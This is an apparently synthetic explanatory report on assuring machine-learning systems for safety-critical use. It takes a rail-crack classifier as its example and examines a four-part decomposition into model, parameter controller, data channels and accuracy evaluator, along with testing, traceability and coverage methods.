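# Decomposing machine-learning systems into model, parameter controller, data channels and accuracy evaluator as a basis for assurance

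## Machine-learning systems and safety assurance: the basic terms

A machine-learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from examples. People write the code that does the learning, but a calculation over data produces the numbers that determine how the finished system responds to an input. Developers now want to use these systems in aircraft, in hospitals and on railways, where a mistake can injure someone. In those fields, a developer usually has to show that software is acceptably safe before it goes into service. One established way is to check the program line by line against written requirements. This is hard to do for a learned system because nobody wrote the numbers that determine its responses. This report examines whether engineers can check such a system part by part instead.

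The four parts come from a general diagram of a learning system in *AutonoML* (2020), a proposed framework for automating machine learning. The model transforms data, the parameter controller is an algorithm that tunes the model, the data channels are controlled routes for the data, and the accuracy evaluator compares outputs with what was expected. The diagram is meant to help software choose, train and retrain models with less human labour. Whether the same division can also support a safety argument is a separate question, and discussing it requires terms from both machine learning and safety engineering.

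### A classifier for cracked rails

Suppose an inspection train carries a camera that photographs the track, and onboard software sorts each image into one of two classes, cracked or sound. Software that sorts inputs into classes is called a classifier. A maintenance crew checks the rail when the classifier flags a crack, but if it misses one, trains keep running over the damaged rail until another check finds the crack or the rail breaks.

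Before the train entered service, the developer tested the classifier on 1,000 images of cracked rails that had not been used to build it. The classifier missed the crack in 50 of them, or 5%. The set contained no images of sound rails, so the test could not measure false alarms.

### From labelled images to a deployed model

The model is the part of the system that transforms data, for example by taking in an image and returning a verdict. For images, the model is usually a neural network, which passes the input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds a number called a bias, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes on the result. The weights and biases are the model's parameters. The same code gives different verdicts with different parameters. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the size of the network,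 that a person or another program chooses before the learning starts.

Training sets the model's parameters. People first label rail images as cracked or sound. A learning algorithm then runs the model on these images, measures how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, repeating this many times. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) point out in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* that the algorithm moves a wrong answer closer to the right one rather than correcting it in one step. Engineers therefore have to define "closer", which they do with a formula called a loss function. The loss function influences everything the model does, but it is not part of the finished product.

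Developers normally split the labelled images into training, validation and test sets. The learning algorithm uses the training set to adjust the model. Developers use the model's score on the validation set to improve the design, for instance to choose between two sizes of network. They should use the test set only to judge the final model, when they plan no further changes. Held-out data is labelled data kept from the learning algorithm and used only to judge the model, such as the 1,000 rail images.

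The term "validation" can mislead readers from other branches of engineering. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2021) notes in a footnote that in machine learning it means frequent scoring by the development team during training, whereas in software engineering it means an independent assessment of whether a system meets its users' needs. A developer who reports that a model "passed validation" may therefore mean something much weaker than a safety assessor understands.

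Deployment means putting the model to work inside a larger system. The computer on the train may be smaller than the machines used for training. Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024) note in *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA memorandum, that developers may prune unused parts of the network or otherwise modify it to fit. The developers then have to confirm that the modified model still performs as the original did. A model is frozen if its parameters never change after deployment.

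Drift is a change, after training, in a model's inputs or in the right answers to them. It can occur even when the model is frozen. The railway might fit a new camera, for example, or decide that hairline marks it used to ignore now count as cracks. Drift is one cause of distribution shift, a mismatch between the training data and the data the model receives in service. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) lists other causes, such as training data that omits some of the intended conditions or comes from a simulator that differs from the real scene.

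The effect can be large. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, a report sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) examined small networks that use a simulated camera image to estimate an aircraft's distance from the runway's centre line and its angle to that line. A network trained on afternoon images had a mean squared error of about 3.3 on other afternoon images and about 69 on night images, some 21 times as much. A network trained on all four lighting conditions in the data had a night error of about 16, still four times its own afternoon error. A railway that trained its classifier on daytime images and later moved its inspections to the night could expect similar trouble, although the size of the effect can't be inferred from a runway simulation.

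### Hazards, requirements and safety cases

Safety engineering starts from harm and works back. In their runway study, Paul and colleagues count as hazards all failure conditions that may lead to injury, illness or death, to loss of or damage to equipment or property, or to damage to the environment. They consider two ways each function can fail. It can stop working, or it can keep working but give wrong results that nobody detects. If the rail classifier's camera fails and an alarm sounds, the railway knows that it must inspect that stretch again. The hazard here is a missed crack, because it produces the same report as a sound rail.

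After engineers identify the hazards and judge how likely and severe they are, they write requirements for what the system must do. One requirement for the classifier might set the maximum share of cracks above a given size that it may miss in specified conditions of light, weather and speed. These conditions make up the operational domain, the range within which the system is meant to work.

Evidence shows that a system meets its requirements. Agogino and colleagues define it as some product of the development work, such as a test record, together with a statement of fact that others can verify. They define assurance as providing justified confidence that people can rely on a product. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Each claim in it needs supporting evidence and reasoning.

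The 5% figure shows why the argument matters as much as the evidence. Suppose the safety case's top claim is that trains can run safely over track that the inspection train has passed. The test result supports this only alongside further claims that the test images resemble the real track and that a 5% miss rate is tolerable. Whether that rate is tolerable depends on how often the train comes back, how fast cracks grow, and what other checks the railway makes, none of which is in the model. Paul and colleagues conclude for aircraft that analysing a model in isolation is not enough, and that the argument has to connect properties such as accuracy to the hazards of the whole system.

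### Tracing code to requirements

Traceability is a strong tool in conventional software assurance. Under DO-178, the widely adopted standard for aircraft software, developers must trace every line of code to a requirement and every requirement to code (*Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems*, 2023). Aravantinos and Diehl describe a typical trace as a comment above a function that gives the number of the requirement it serves. A requirement such as "detect obstacles" is too broad to trace this way, so engineers first break it into low-level requirements, each precise enough for a programmer to write the code without further information.

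Tracing between requirements and code helps reveal gaps. Code that traces to no requirement may be superfluous, or it may add an unwanted function. A requirement that traces to no code has probably been forgotten. Aravantinos and Diehl regard tracing as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, one that at least forces people to think about why each piece of code is there.

In the rail classifier, the code that multiplies and adds will trace easily to a requirement, but much the same code could tell cats from dogs. The weights make it a crack detector, and no single weight traces to a requirement. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, attribute the difficulty to the weights, which people cannot interpret. Aravantinos and Diehl go further and attribute it to the task. They argue that if engineers could break "recognise a crack"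 into low-level requirements, they could also program the steps by hand, and that engineers turn to neural networks where such attempts have failed. On this account, a better tool for interpreting weights would help, but it would not supply the missing requirements.

According to the National Academies, the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples, which is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore propose keeping traceability as far as possible, with the training set, the network design and the settings of the learning process standing in for low-level requirements. Engineers divide the operational domain into pieces, such as tunnels, junctions and wet track for a railway, and link each image to the piece it represents. A piece with no images then shows up as a gap, much as a forgotten requirement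 does.

This recovers some of the value of tracing, but the link is weaker. A conventional trace leads from a requirement to the component that implements it. Here the trace leads to the data from which an algorithm derived that component, and a full set of wet-track images does not prove that the model detects cracks on wet track. There is still no settled replacement for conventional tracing, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year US project, recommends new standards specific to AI.

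### Structural coverage

Structural coverage, the other conventional tool that fails, measures how much of a program's internal structure the tests have exercised. In ordinary software, it identifies lines whose behaviour nobody has seen because no test has run them. But a neural network runs nearly all its code on every input. *DeepXplore* (2017) reports that ten randomly chosen inputs ran every line of code in each of 15 networks, whose tasks ranged from reading digits to detecting malware. Bezzecchi and colleagues say that a single test case can achieve this.

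Stricter measures, such as modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), are no better. MC/DC is used for critical software and requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can independently affect the outcome. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) points out that full MC/DC coverage of a neural network is either trivial or intractable, depending on the neurons' activation function. It is trivial with a smooth function such as tanh, because there are no branches to cover. It becomes intractable with the common ReLU function, which turns negative numbers into zero, because every neuron is then a branch and each added neuron doubles the number of on-off combinations.

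Researchers have therefore tried to measure coverage of the neurons instead. Neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* introduced, is the fraction of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input. It can distinguish between test sets that line coverage cannot. The ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most 34% of the neurons, and less than 2% in large image classifiers. But the score depends heavily on the network and the threshold. On one standard collection of handwritten digits, all 10,000 test images together covered between 58% and 84% of the neurons in the *DeepXplore* networks. *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018) recounts another group's experiment, in which 25 random images from the same collection covered close to 100% of the neurons but left wrong behaviour undiscovered.

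A coverage score could still be useful if raising it led to better models. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, tested this on four datasets and nine models. They generated altered images, sorted them into those that raised coverage and those that did not, and retrained models on each kind. The two groups of retrained models did not differ significantly in quality. Methods that use the network's parameters to calculate a damaging change to an image also uncovered more failures than coverage-driven methods. However, retraining on the parameter-based examples did not repair the failures found by coverage-driven methods, so those failures were not just a subset of the others.

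High neuron coverage means that the tests exercised many of the features the model learned in training. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) argues that this may simply be because the test set has the same biases as the training set, a problem that no improved metric would remove. If both sets of rail photographs show only dry track, coverage can be excellent even though wet track is untested.

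*An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) argues that structural coverage criteria are more likely than others to enter certification, because they resemble what the field already uses for ordinary software. That may be a fair prediction about regulators, but it is not evidence that the criteria find dangerous faults. New variants have kept appearing, and *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) tabulates proposals from 2017 to 2024. With all of them, engineers can only guess afterwards what a given neuron responds to, whereas a branch in ordinary code exists because a programmer thought of a case.

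### Four parts and where assurance might rest

Lines of code and single neurons are thus poor units for a safety argument, and dividing the system into four parts provides larger ones. In the rail system, the model classifies each photograph of the track as "cracked" or "sound". The parameter controller is the learning algorithm that sets the model's weights. The data channels are the controlled routes that carry labelled photographs to the training process and live photographs to the model on the train. The accuracy evaluator compares the model's classifications with the correct labels and produces a score, here 50 cracks missed out of 1,000.

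Engineers disagree about what assurance should be based on. Some would specify and test each part separately, some would freeze the model and assure the training process, and some would rely on monitoring the model in operation and overriding it when necessary. Others hold that safety is a property of the whole system and cannot be established by checking the parts alone. Much of the disagreement is about whether the accuracy evaluator can be independent of what it evaluates, whether measured accuracy is sufficient evidence of safety, and whether training and deployment can be kept separate.

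## The four parts and how they work together

The four-part division comes from *AutonoML*, which David Jacob Kedziora, Katarzyna Musial and Bogdan Gabrys of the University of Technology Sydney posted as a preprint in 2020 and published in a journal in 2024. Most of the paper surveys research on automating machine learning, including software that chooses the type of model for a task. It also builds up a series of diagrams of an automated system. The basic unit in every diagram is the ML component, which contains the four parts and an interface.

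### Inside the ML component

The decomposition starts with a set of possible queries, Q, a set of possible responses, R, and an ideal mapping from Q to R. Nobody knows the ideal mapping for all of Q, so a data scientist builds a model, M: Q → R, to approximate it and uses a learning algorithm to adjust M. For the rail classifier, Q contains every photograph the inspection camera could take, and R contains the two verdicts, "cracked" and "sound". The ideal mapping gives the right verdict on every photograph.

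The model and the parameter controller are the central elements. The parameter controller can access all the model's properties and set all its parameters. Kedziora and colleagues describe much of the rest as a wrapper that gives these two a flexible interface.

In the ML component, the model exists from the start, whereas many coding packages treat it as something the learning algorithm produces at the end. The model starts with default parameter values so that the system can answer queries at any time. An untrained crack detector would therefore return verdicts like a trained one, and something other than the model has to stop people from relying on the untrained detector's verdicts.

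Two data controllers manage the data channels. The inflow data controller routes arriving data to whichever part needs it. The outflow data controller either passes on the model's outputs or holds them back. During training, for instance, it should keep the classifier's outputs from reaching the maintenance crew.

The accuracy evaluator can produce a score only when the expected outputs are available. The component interface receives instructions from a user or another program, turns them into control signals for the other parts, and sends back scores and progress reports. The diagram also allows for a set of models, because some learning algorithms work on several copies of a model at once.

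### Three commands

Kedziora and colleagues list five modes in which a model can operate: training, validation, testing, deployment and adaptation. Adaptation means retuning the parameters because the model's quality has fallen. Two learning algorithms may need different steps in the same mode, so the interface has to translate each mode into simpler commands, and Kedziora and colleagues propose three such commands.

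- **Update** starts the parameter controller, which tunes the model until it reaches a stopping condition such as a time limit. The route of the data depends on the algorithm. The inflow controller may send photographs and labels straight to the parameter controller. Or it may send the photographs to the model and the labels to the accuracy evaluator, whose scores then go to the parameter controller.
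- **Validate** produces a score. The inflow controller sends photographs to the model and their labels to the evaluator. The outflow controller sends the model's verdicts to the evaluator as well, and the evaluator compares the two.
- **Propagate** puts the model to use. The inflow controller sends photographs to the model, and the outflow controller passes the verdicts downstream, here to the maintenance crew. This route needs no labels and bypasses the evaluator.

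Deployment needs only the propagate command. Validation and testing both use the validate command and usually differ only in their data. This matters for a safety case because the component would perform the same steps on the 1,000 held-out rail images as on images the developer had already used to choose between designs, and the scores would look alike. Whether a score is a fair test depends on the data's history, which none of the three commands records.

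The modes can also overlap. When people need a system quickly, they may start using a model while the parameter controller is still training it.

### Fitting a line without an evaluator

The simpler of the two worked examples in *AutonoML* fits a straight line, y = ax + b, to a set of points. The line is the model, and a and b are its parameters, which start at the default values 1 and 0. The parameter controller is a least-squares estimator, which finds the values of a and b that minimize the sum of the squared vertical distances between the points and the line.

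The user imports a training set in which each item has an input x and an expected output Y. The data waits in a buffer until the user orders training. The interface then signals the estimator, which signals back that it needs the training set, and the interface instructs the buffer to send it. The estimator calculates

a = Σ(x − x̄)(Y − Ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²  and  b = Ȳ − a·x̄,

where x̄ and Ȳ are the averages of the inputs and expected outputs. In the example, the new values are a = 2 and b = 5, which is what the points (0, 5), (1, 7) and (2, 9) would give. The estimator sets the model's parameters to these values and signals that training is complete.

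When the user orders deployment, the interface opens the route from the buffer to the model. The model returns 2x + 5 for each new value of x, and the outflow controller passes the result to the user. For example, an input of 10 gives 25.

This process involves no explicit score. The formula has a measure of error built in, but the estimator never runs the model to measure its performance, and the accuracy evaluator does nothing. The user has a working model but no figure for its quality on new data, unless somebody issues a separate validate command.

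### Breeding networks with an evaluator

The other example trains small neural networks to classify inputs. Its parameter controller is a genetic algorithm, which scores a population of candidate models and uses the scores to produce the next population. Here the population is four networks of the same type, each with its own weights and biases.

In each round, the inflow controller sends the training inputs to all four networks and the expected outputs to the evaluator. Each network classifies the inputs, and the outflow controller sends the classifications to the evaluator. The evaluator then calculates a logistic loss for each network, a score that is much higher for confident mistakes. With the usual form of this loss, a network that gives a cracked rail a 90% chance of being cracked has a loss of about 0.11 on that image, while one that gives it a 10% chance has a loss of about 2.30.

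The genetic algorithm receives the four scores and the four sets of parameters and selects parameters for a new population. It may keep the best network unchanged (elitism), combine parameters from two networks (crossover), or make small random changes (mutation). It repeats the round on the same training data until it reaches a stopping condition. Usually only the best network then goes into service.

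The parameter controller in this example receives only parameters and scores, not images or labels, so everything the networks learn about the task comes through the evaluator. If a railway's evaluator penalised false alarms more heavily than missed cracks, the genetic algorithm would favour networks that rarely raise an alarm. A faulty evaluator could therefore ruin these networks, although it would not affect the fitted line.

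### Where the score goes

These examples show why Kedziora and colleagues distinguish two uses of a score. In learning-driven evaluation, the evaluator sends the score to the parameter controller, which uses it to improve the model. The genetic algorithm depends on this. In testing-driven evaluation, the evaluator sends the score to the interface, which passes it on to people or other systems. The 5% miss rate on held-out rail images is one such score. The same evaluator can produce scores for both uses, and the calculation may be identical.

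Most learning algorithms, apart from a few direct formulas such as least squares, evaluate accuracy in some form as they run, so scoring can take place even when the evaluator is idle. The diagram shows only whether this feedback is exposed. Deep-network training exposes its error calculations, whereas a standard solver for quadratic programming, a type of optimisation problem, does the equivalent work internally. Exposed feedback gives engineers more control over the learning, which they can use to make it better or worse.

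The scores that drive learning can also come from outside the component. In reinforcement learning, the system has no list of right answers and learns from a reward, which often arrives only after the model's output has had an effect downstream. The diagram therefore allows for a delayed score as well as one from the component's own evaluator. On the railway, the delayed score might come from crews' reports on the rails they inspected.

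The boundary between the two uses becomes less clear when software also chooses the hyperparameters. In the automated search that *AutonoML* describes, an optimiser outside the component creates a candidate, has it trained and validated, reads the score and tries another. It looks for the hyperparameters λ* with the lowest average loss over k divisions of the data into training and validation sets:

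λ* = argmin over λ of (1/k) Σᵢ L(A_λ, D_train,ᵢ, D_valid,ᵢ).

Here A_λ is the combination of model and learning algorithm with hyperparameters λ, and L is its loss. Each score leaves the component through the interface and does not tune the parameters, so for the component it is testing-driven. But the optimiser uses the score to choose the next candidate, so the larger system learns from it. The winning candidate's validation score is therefore not an independent test result.

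At the end of the search, the optimiser retrains the winning component on all the development data and deploys it without scoring the new parameters. The safety case for the rail classifier would also need a test of the final model on images that were not used in the search.

### Pipelines, drift and background retraining

A practical system often chains several data transformations. The rail system might correct the brightness of a photograph, crop it to the rail, and then classify it. Kedziora and colleagues call this a pipeline and give it the same kind of wrapper as a single component, with its own interface, data controllers and accuracy evaluator.

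One example pipeline has seven components and takes queries that combine an image with tabular data. Three neural-network layers classify the image. In parallel, one component condenses the tabular data, another groups similar cases, and a decision tree makes an early classification. A further classifier combines these results, and the pipeline averages that classifier's answer with the image network's.

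In this pipeline, the image layers learn from an evaluator's explicit scores, but the classifier that combines the tabular results does not. The components that condense and group the data have no right answers to compare with, so accuracy in the usual sense does not apply to them. An evaluator can still score the pipeline's final answer. That score usually matches the accuracy of the last component, but it may differ when the pipeline merges several outputs. Good scores for separate components therefore don't establish that the whole pipeline is good.

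To keep a system working for years, Kedziora and colleagues group pipelines into bundles. One bundle is in service while another holds pipelines still in development, or on "probation". A bundle manager can add and remove pipelines or move them between the two. An adaptor above it periodically polls the evaluator for the performance of each deployed pipeline. When signs of drift pass a threshold, the adaptor instructs the bundle manager to deal with the failing pipeline, for example by replacing it with one that has been training in the background. *AutonoML* compares this to page flipping in computer graphics, where a program draws the next image out of sight while the current one stays on the screen.

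A method called Paired Learners needs only two pipelines. One learns from all the data since it started, and the other learns only from recent data. If the second does sufficiently better, the system resets the first.

Suppose the railway fits a new camera and the classifier's accuracy falls. A classifier trained in the background on the new images could take over without anyone intervening. This is useful for automation, but it gives the evaluator much more influence. A wrong score could mislead the people reading it, as in the earlier test, but it could also put a worse model into service or keep a bad one there.

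The evaluator also needs expected outputs, which may arrive late or not at all once the system is in service. A maintenance crew visits the rails that the classifier flags, so the railway soon learns about false alarms, but the crew has no such reason to visit rails classified as sound. The adaptor could therefore poll the evaluator for months and receive a steady score while the number of missed cracks rose. Some drift detectors don't need expected outputs because they examine only the incoming data, but they can't show whether the classifications are right.

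### What the design is for

*AutonoML* aims for automation in which people would ideally only set up the task and supply expert knowledge. Kedziora, Musial and Gabrys accept that the appropriate degree of autonomy in different settings is debatable, but their diagrams address how to achieve autonomy, and the position of the evaluator reflects that purpose.

The evaluator sits inside the ML component, and the same interface controls both it and the parameter controller. A component doesn't always need an evaluator, because some algorithms look for new patterns in data, a task for which accuracy has no clear meaning. Kedziora and colleagues require test data to be distinct from training and validation data, but they don't require a separate team to write the evaluator or a separate computer to run it. Safety engineers would therefore be adding to the design if they made the evaluator independent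 for assurance.

The larger diagrams contain another evaluator, outside the component, which assesses candidates during the search by instructing the component, through the interface, to carry out an evaluation. Its position outside the component does not guarantee independence, since it may rely on a score that the component itself calculated. For an independent check, the railway could send the held-out images through the propagate route and compare the verdicts with the labels in separate software, so that the component never receives the labels.

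Kedziora and colleagues also say that accuracy is only one measure of model quality. Others include running time, complexity, interpretability, robustness, fairness and cost. They leave the outer evaluator abstract so that it can take these other measures into account, but note that most search methods of the previous decade ignored them, partly because error is easier to calculate and compare across models. It would therefore be a mistake to treat the accuracy evaluator as a safety evaluator.

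They call the framework a preliminary attempt at synthesis and do not present the diagram as the best way to divide a learning system. They also ask whether a separate inflow controller for every component would use too many resources. Their stronger claim is that any truly general alternative should support the same processes and communications. They accept that modular design may not suit future systems, since deep networks sometimes perform best through obscure arrangements of small elements. A safety argument that relies on the four parts therefore has to show that the system under review has them.

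### The critic and the fixed standard in 1978

Researchers were separating the learner from its evaluator long before automated machine learning. Smith, Mitchell and colleagues (1977), in *A Model for Learning Systems*, listed six functional components that they considered essential to any learning system. Buchanan, Mitchell and colleagues (1978), in *Models of Learning Systems*, developed the scheme to compare programs from control engineering, pattern recognition and artificial intelligence, fields whose researchers often described the same problem in different words.

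The performance element carries out the task, and the instance selector chooses training examples for it. The critic analyses the performance element's output against a standard. The learning element turns the critic's advice into specific changes to the rules or parameters. These parts exchange information through a blackboard, a shared database that also holds the current parameters. The sixth component, the world model, contains the system's fixed assumptions, including the task definition and the critic's standard of performance. The learning system uses the world model but cannot alter it.

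One of their examples is close to the rail classifier. A program multiplies each feature of a pattern by a weight, adds the results, and uses the total to classify the pattern. The critic calculates the difference between the output and the known correct answer, and the learning element adjusts the weights to reduce the mean squared error. After training, the weights stay constant, so in present terms this is a frozen model, and its critic is a simple accuracy evaluator.

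Buchanan and colleagues describe three roles for a critic: evaluating performance, locating the cause of an error, and recommending a repair. In a program that learned to play poker, the critic judged whether a bet was acceptable, identified the features of the game that mattered, and supplied the bet the program should have made. In some systems the critic was a person. The accuracy evaluator in *AutonoML* has only the first role, so it can show that the rail classifier missed 50 cracks but not why.

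In *The Role of the Critic in Learning Systems* (1981), Dietterich and Buchanan distinguished between critics that take their standard from an external source of knowledge and those that use an internal source or search deeply through the consequences of an action. A label from a human rail inspector would be an external standard.

The fixed world model is useful for assurance because it stops the learner from improving its score by changing the standard. However, this protection applies only within one layer. Buchanan and colleagues also describe layered systems, in which a higher learning system can change the world model of the one below. In Arthur Samuel's checkers program, the lower layer adjusted the weights in a formula for ranking moves, while the upper layer changed which features of the board the formula used. The human designer is the final critic, above the top layer. The hyperparameter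 search in *AutonoML* has a similar structure, since the optimiser changes settings that are fixed for the parameter controller. Engineers who rely on a fixed standard therefore need to find out which layers could change it.

Buchanan and colleagues warn that their components are functions and may not correspond to physical parts of a program. They also say the line between critic and learning element is "not sharp", because either could work out the remedy for an error. By convention, they have the critic decide what kind of change to make and the learning element decide how to make it. They add that designers often leave world-model assumptions hidden in the other components, and recommend stating these assumptions openly where possible.

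The parameter controller and the accuracy evaluator may be separate boxes in a diagram but share code, so one fault can affect both. Suppose a faulty routine swaps some "cracked" and "sound" labels before sending them to both parts. The parameter controller would train the model on the wrong answers, and the evaluator would then score those answers as correct.

### The names side by side

*Flowcean* (Schmidt, Plambeck and colleagues, 2024) presents a software framework with a similar division. The framework is for learning models of systems that combine physical equipment with digital control, such as power grids. An environment supplies data, transforms prepare it, and a learner produces a model. To evaluate the model, a second environment supplies unseen data, and metrics compare the model's outputs with the real system's behaviour. The table shows the closest matches to the four parts.

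| Part | *AutonoML* | *Models of Learning Systems* | Schmidt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Data transformation | Performance element | Model, with any transforms that prepare its inputs |
| Parameter controller | Parameter controller | Learning element | Learner |
| Data channels | Inflow and outflow data controllers | Instance selector and blackboard | Environments |
| Accuracy evaluator | Accuracy evaluator | Critic, using the standard in the world model | Metrics in an evaluation strategy |

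The matches are loose. An instance selector may choose examples to correct a weakness in the performance element, whereas an inflow controller only routes data. The blackboard carries messages and also stores the current parameters. The transforms in *Flowcean* appear beside the model because *AutonoML* treats data preparation as part of a pipeline.

Schmidt and colleagues separate the learner from the model partly so that people can use the model without the learning algorithm. This would suit a railway that wanted to install only a frozen classifier on the train. They also give evaluation its own data source. This makes the separation of training and test data easier to see than in the ML component, where both pass through one inflow controller.

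A separate source in the software does not guarantee independent data, as Schmidt and colleagues' demonstration with a simulated water tank shows. They converted 250 readings of the inflow and water level into 248 overlapping sequences of three readings each, then used 80% of the sequences for training and 20% for evaluation. A regression tree, which predicts a number through a series of yes-or-no tests, had a mean absolute error of 0.0206, against 0.0639 for a neural network. They present these figures only to illustrate the workflow. The training and evaluation environments both drew on the same simulated tank, so the scores are weak evidence of how either model would perform on a different tank.

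## The view that each part should carry its own specification and tests

Engineers who build complicated equipment usually specify and test each part before they assemble the whole. In a machine-learning system, the model, the parameter controller, the data channels and the accuracy evaluator would each have their own requirements, tests and records, and the safety case would draw on all of them.

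The practical case for this is good because separate tests help engineers locate faults. Suppose the rail classifier's miss rate rises from 5% to 12% after a software update. Engineers who can test only the complete system know that something is wrong, but they may spend weeks retraining a model that isn't at fault. Engineers with tests for each part might find that the inflow data controller now halves the brightness of every photograph, while all the other parts still pass. They can then repair that controller, repeat its tests and confirm the classifier's score without changing the model's parameters.

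Separate specifications also make clear who must produce each piece of evidence. Siebert, Joeckel and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Guidelines for Assessing Qualities of Machine Learning Systems*, sort quality measures into five views (model, data, system, infrastructure and environment) and suggest linking them to roles such as data scientist and data engineer. They developed their list for a Fujitsu system that categorises purchase orders, and later case studies at Fujitsu found the measures meaningful to developers. Siebert and colleagues do not say how to combine the measures into a judgement of the whole system.

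In *The ML Test Score* (2017), Breck, Cai and colleagues drew on their experience running machine-learning systems in production at Google to write an earlier checklist of 28 tests and monitoring needs. They wanted to show whether a system was ready for production and to reduce later maintenance work. They noted that specific tests are hard to write because it is difficult to specify a model's predictions in advance. Later work has added tests by independent teams, measures tied to particular parts, and contracts that state the conditions under which a result holds.

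### Testing the model

Engineers can't specify the rail classifier completely, but they can specify some properties that any acceptable model must have. The simplest properties concern the form and timing of the output. For example, given any photograph of the right size, the model must return "cracked" or "sound" within 50 milliseconds.

Robustness is a more demanding property. It requires that small changes to an input leave the verdict alone. For a photograph x and a tolerance ε, the requirement might be

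M(x′) = M(x) for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at every pixel i.

Testing can only sample the altered photographs, but software can sometimes prove the property for all of them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, October 2026), a research agenda, describes methods that combine bound propagation with branch-and-bound search. The software calculates the range of values each neuron can take when every pixel varies within the tolerance. If the "cracked" score stays above the "sound" score throughout, the property holds. If the ranges are too wide to tell, the software splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again. These methods now work on networks of the size that control and perception tasks need.

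Such a proof covers only the photographs and tolerance in the specification. It doesn't show that the original verdict was right, because a model that answers "sound" to everything is perfectly robust.

Metamorphic tests check whether a model's outputs relate as they should when an engineer changes the input in a known way. A mirror image of a cracked rail still shows a cracked rail, so the model should give both images the same verdict. If its verdicts differ for 30 of 1,000 mirrored pairs, it has made at least 30 mistakes. The test needs no labels, which makes it useful for images collected in service, where labels are scarce. A model that always answers "sound" would also pass, but engineers can catch it with a different test, for example by adding a realistic crack to a photograph of a sound rail and checking that the verdict changes.

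### Testing the parameter controller

Siebert and colleagues treat the training algorithm as conventional software, which engineers can assess under existing standards. People wrote its code to carry out a stated calculation, so engineers can trace that code to requirements.

Engineers can also test the estimator on problems with known answers. For the straight-line example in *AutonoML*, they could generate points from y = 2x + 5 and check that the estimator returns a = 2 and b = 5. If they add random noise to the points, the estimates should get closer to 2 and 5 as the number of points grows.

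This test needs changing for a neural network, because different weights can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their connections, changes the order of the weights but not the outputs. The engineer should therefore check whether training recovers a known rule. One could draw synthetic rails, label as "cracked" any with a dark line longer than 20 pixels, train a network on them, and test it on new drawings. If the network fails, that would suggest a fault in the controller or its settings. If it succeeds, the controller can learn that rule, which may be much easier than learning to recognise real cracks.

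Repeatability is the other main property. Training usually starts from random weights, which the computer generates from a number called a seed. An engineer can require training with the same seed, data and hardware to produce the same parameters each time, or parameters within a small tolerance if parallel calculations round differently. Different seeds will produce different parameters, but the performance should stay within a specified range. Suppose five training runs produce classifiers that miss 48, 50, 51, 53 and 90 of 1,000 cracks. The average is about 58 even though one classifier misses 90, so the specification should limit the worst run as well as the average.

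Siebert and colleagues also list stability, meaning that training on different subsets of the data gives repeatable results. Smith, Martinez and colleagues (2023) go further in *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, which describes a method from Sandia National Laboratories. They ask an assessment team independent of the developers to review the source code, then train and evaluate the model in an environment like the deployed one. This can reveal undocumented steps that the developers would repeat unnoticed in their own runs. But it requires access to the training data and algorithm, which a supplier may not want to give.

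### Testing the data channels

A schema specifies the form data must take. For the rail system, it might require photographs of a certain size, brightness values between 0 and 255, a time and location for each photograph, and a label of either "cracked" or "sound" for each training example. Software can check every item as it arrives and reject or report those that don't conform.

A photograph can satisfy the schema and still be wrong for the model. Suppose the training software divides brightness by 255 before passing a photograph to the model, but the software on the train omits this step. The numbers are still valid, but the deployed model receives them on a scale 255 times larger than the one it learned from. Such a difference between the data a model receives in training and in service is called training-serving skew, and unlike drift, it can be present from the first day of service.

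Google's rubric, *What's your ML Test Score?*, already covered this problem. According to a blog summary by Bajaj (2017), it includes a check that the training and serving software use the same features, the measured properties that a model takes as input. For the rail system, the most direct check is to send the same raw photographs along both routes and compare the numbers that reach the model, which should match exactly or within a stated rounding error. An engineer can run this test without labels, before deployment and after every software update.

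Engineers also need to compare the two collections of photographs, because these can differ even when the software matches. Smith and colleagues tell the assessment team to compare training and evaluation data with samples from the place of deployment. Siebert and colleagues suggest statistical tests such as the two-sample t-test, which compares averages. An average can miss a serious change. If half the photographs become darker and half become brighter by the same amount, the mean brightness stays the same. A useful specification would therefore also cover the spread of values and the share of photographs from tunnels, junctions and wet track.

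Smith and colleagues treat each flow of data, from the sensor through processing and storage to the displayed result, as an interface that an assessor can test for weaknesses. These include deliberate interference, in which an attacker might replace the saved model, change its alarm threshold, or alter the data during an update. If the developer ran the model's own tests on the original file, they would not reveal any of these changes, so the specification for the channels should also require proof that the deployed file and settings are the approved ones.

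### Testing the accuracy evaluator

An engineer can test an evaluator by giving it models with known faults. If a model labels every photograph "sound", the evaluator should report that it missed all 1,000 cracks in the rail developer's test set. The engineer should check the count as well as the percentage, because if a faulty routine had relabelled 100 of the cracked rails as sound, the evaluator would report 900 misses out of 900, still a 100% miss rate.

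A model that answers "cracked" to every photograph should also receive a bad score, because it would send crews to inspect the entire railway. But it would receive a perfect score on this test set, which has no photographs of sound rails. Testing the broken model therefore reveals a gap in the data, not an error in the calculation.

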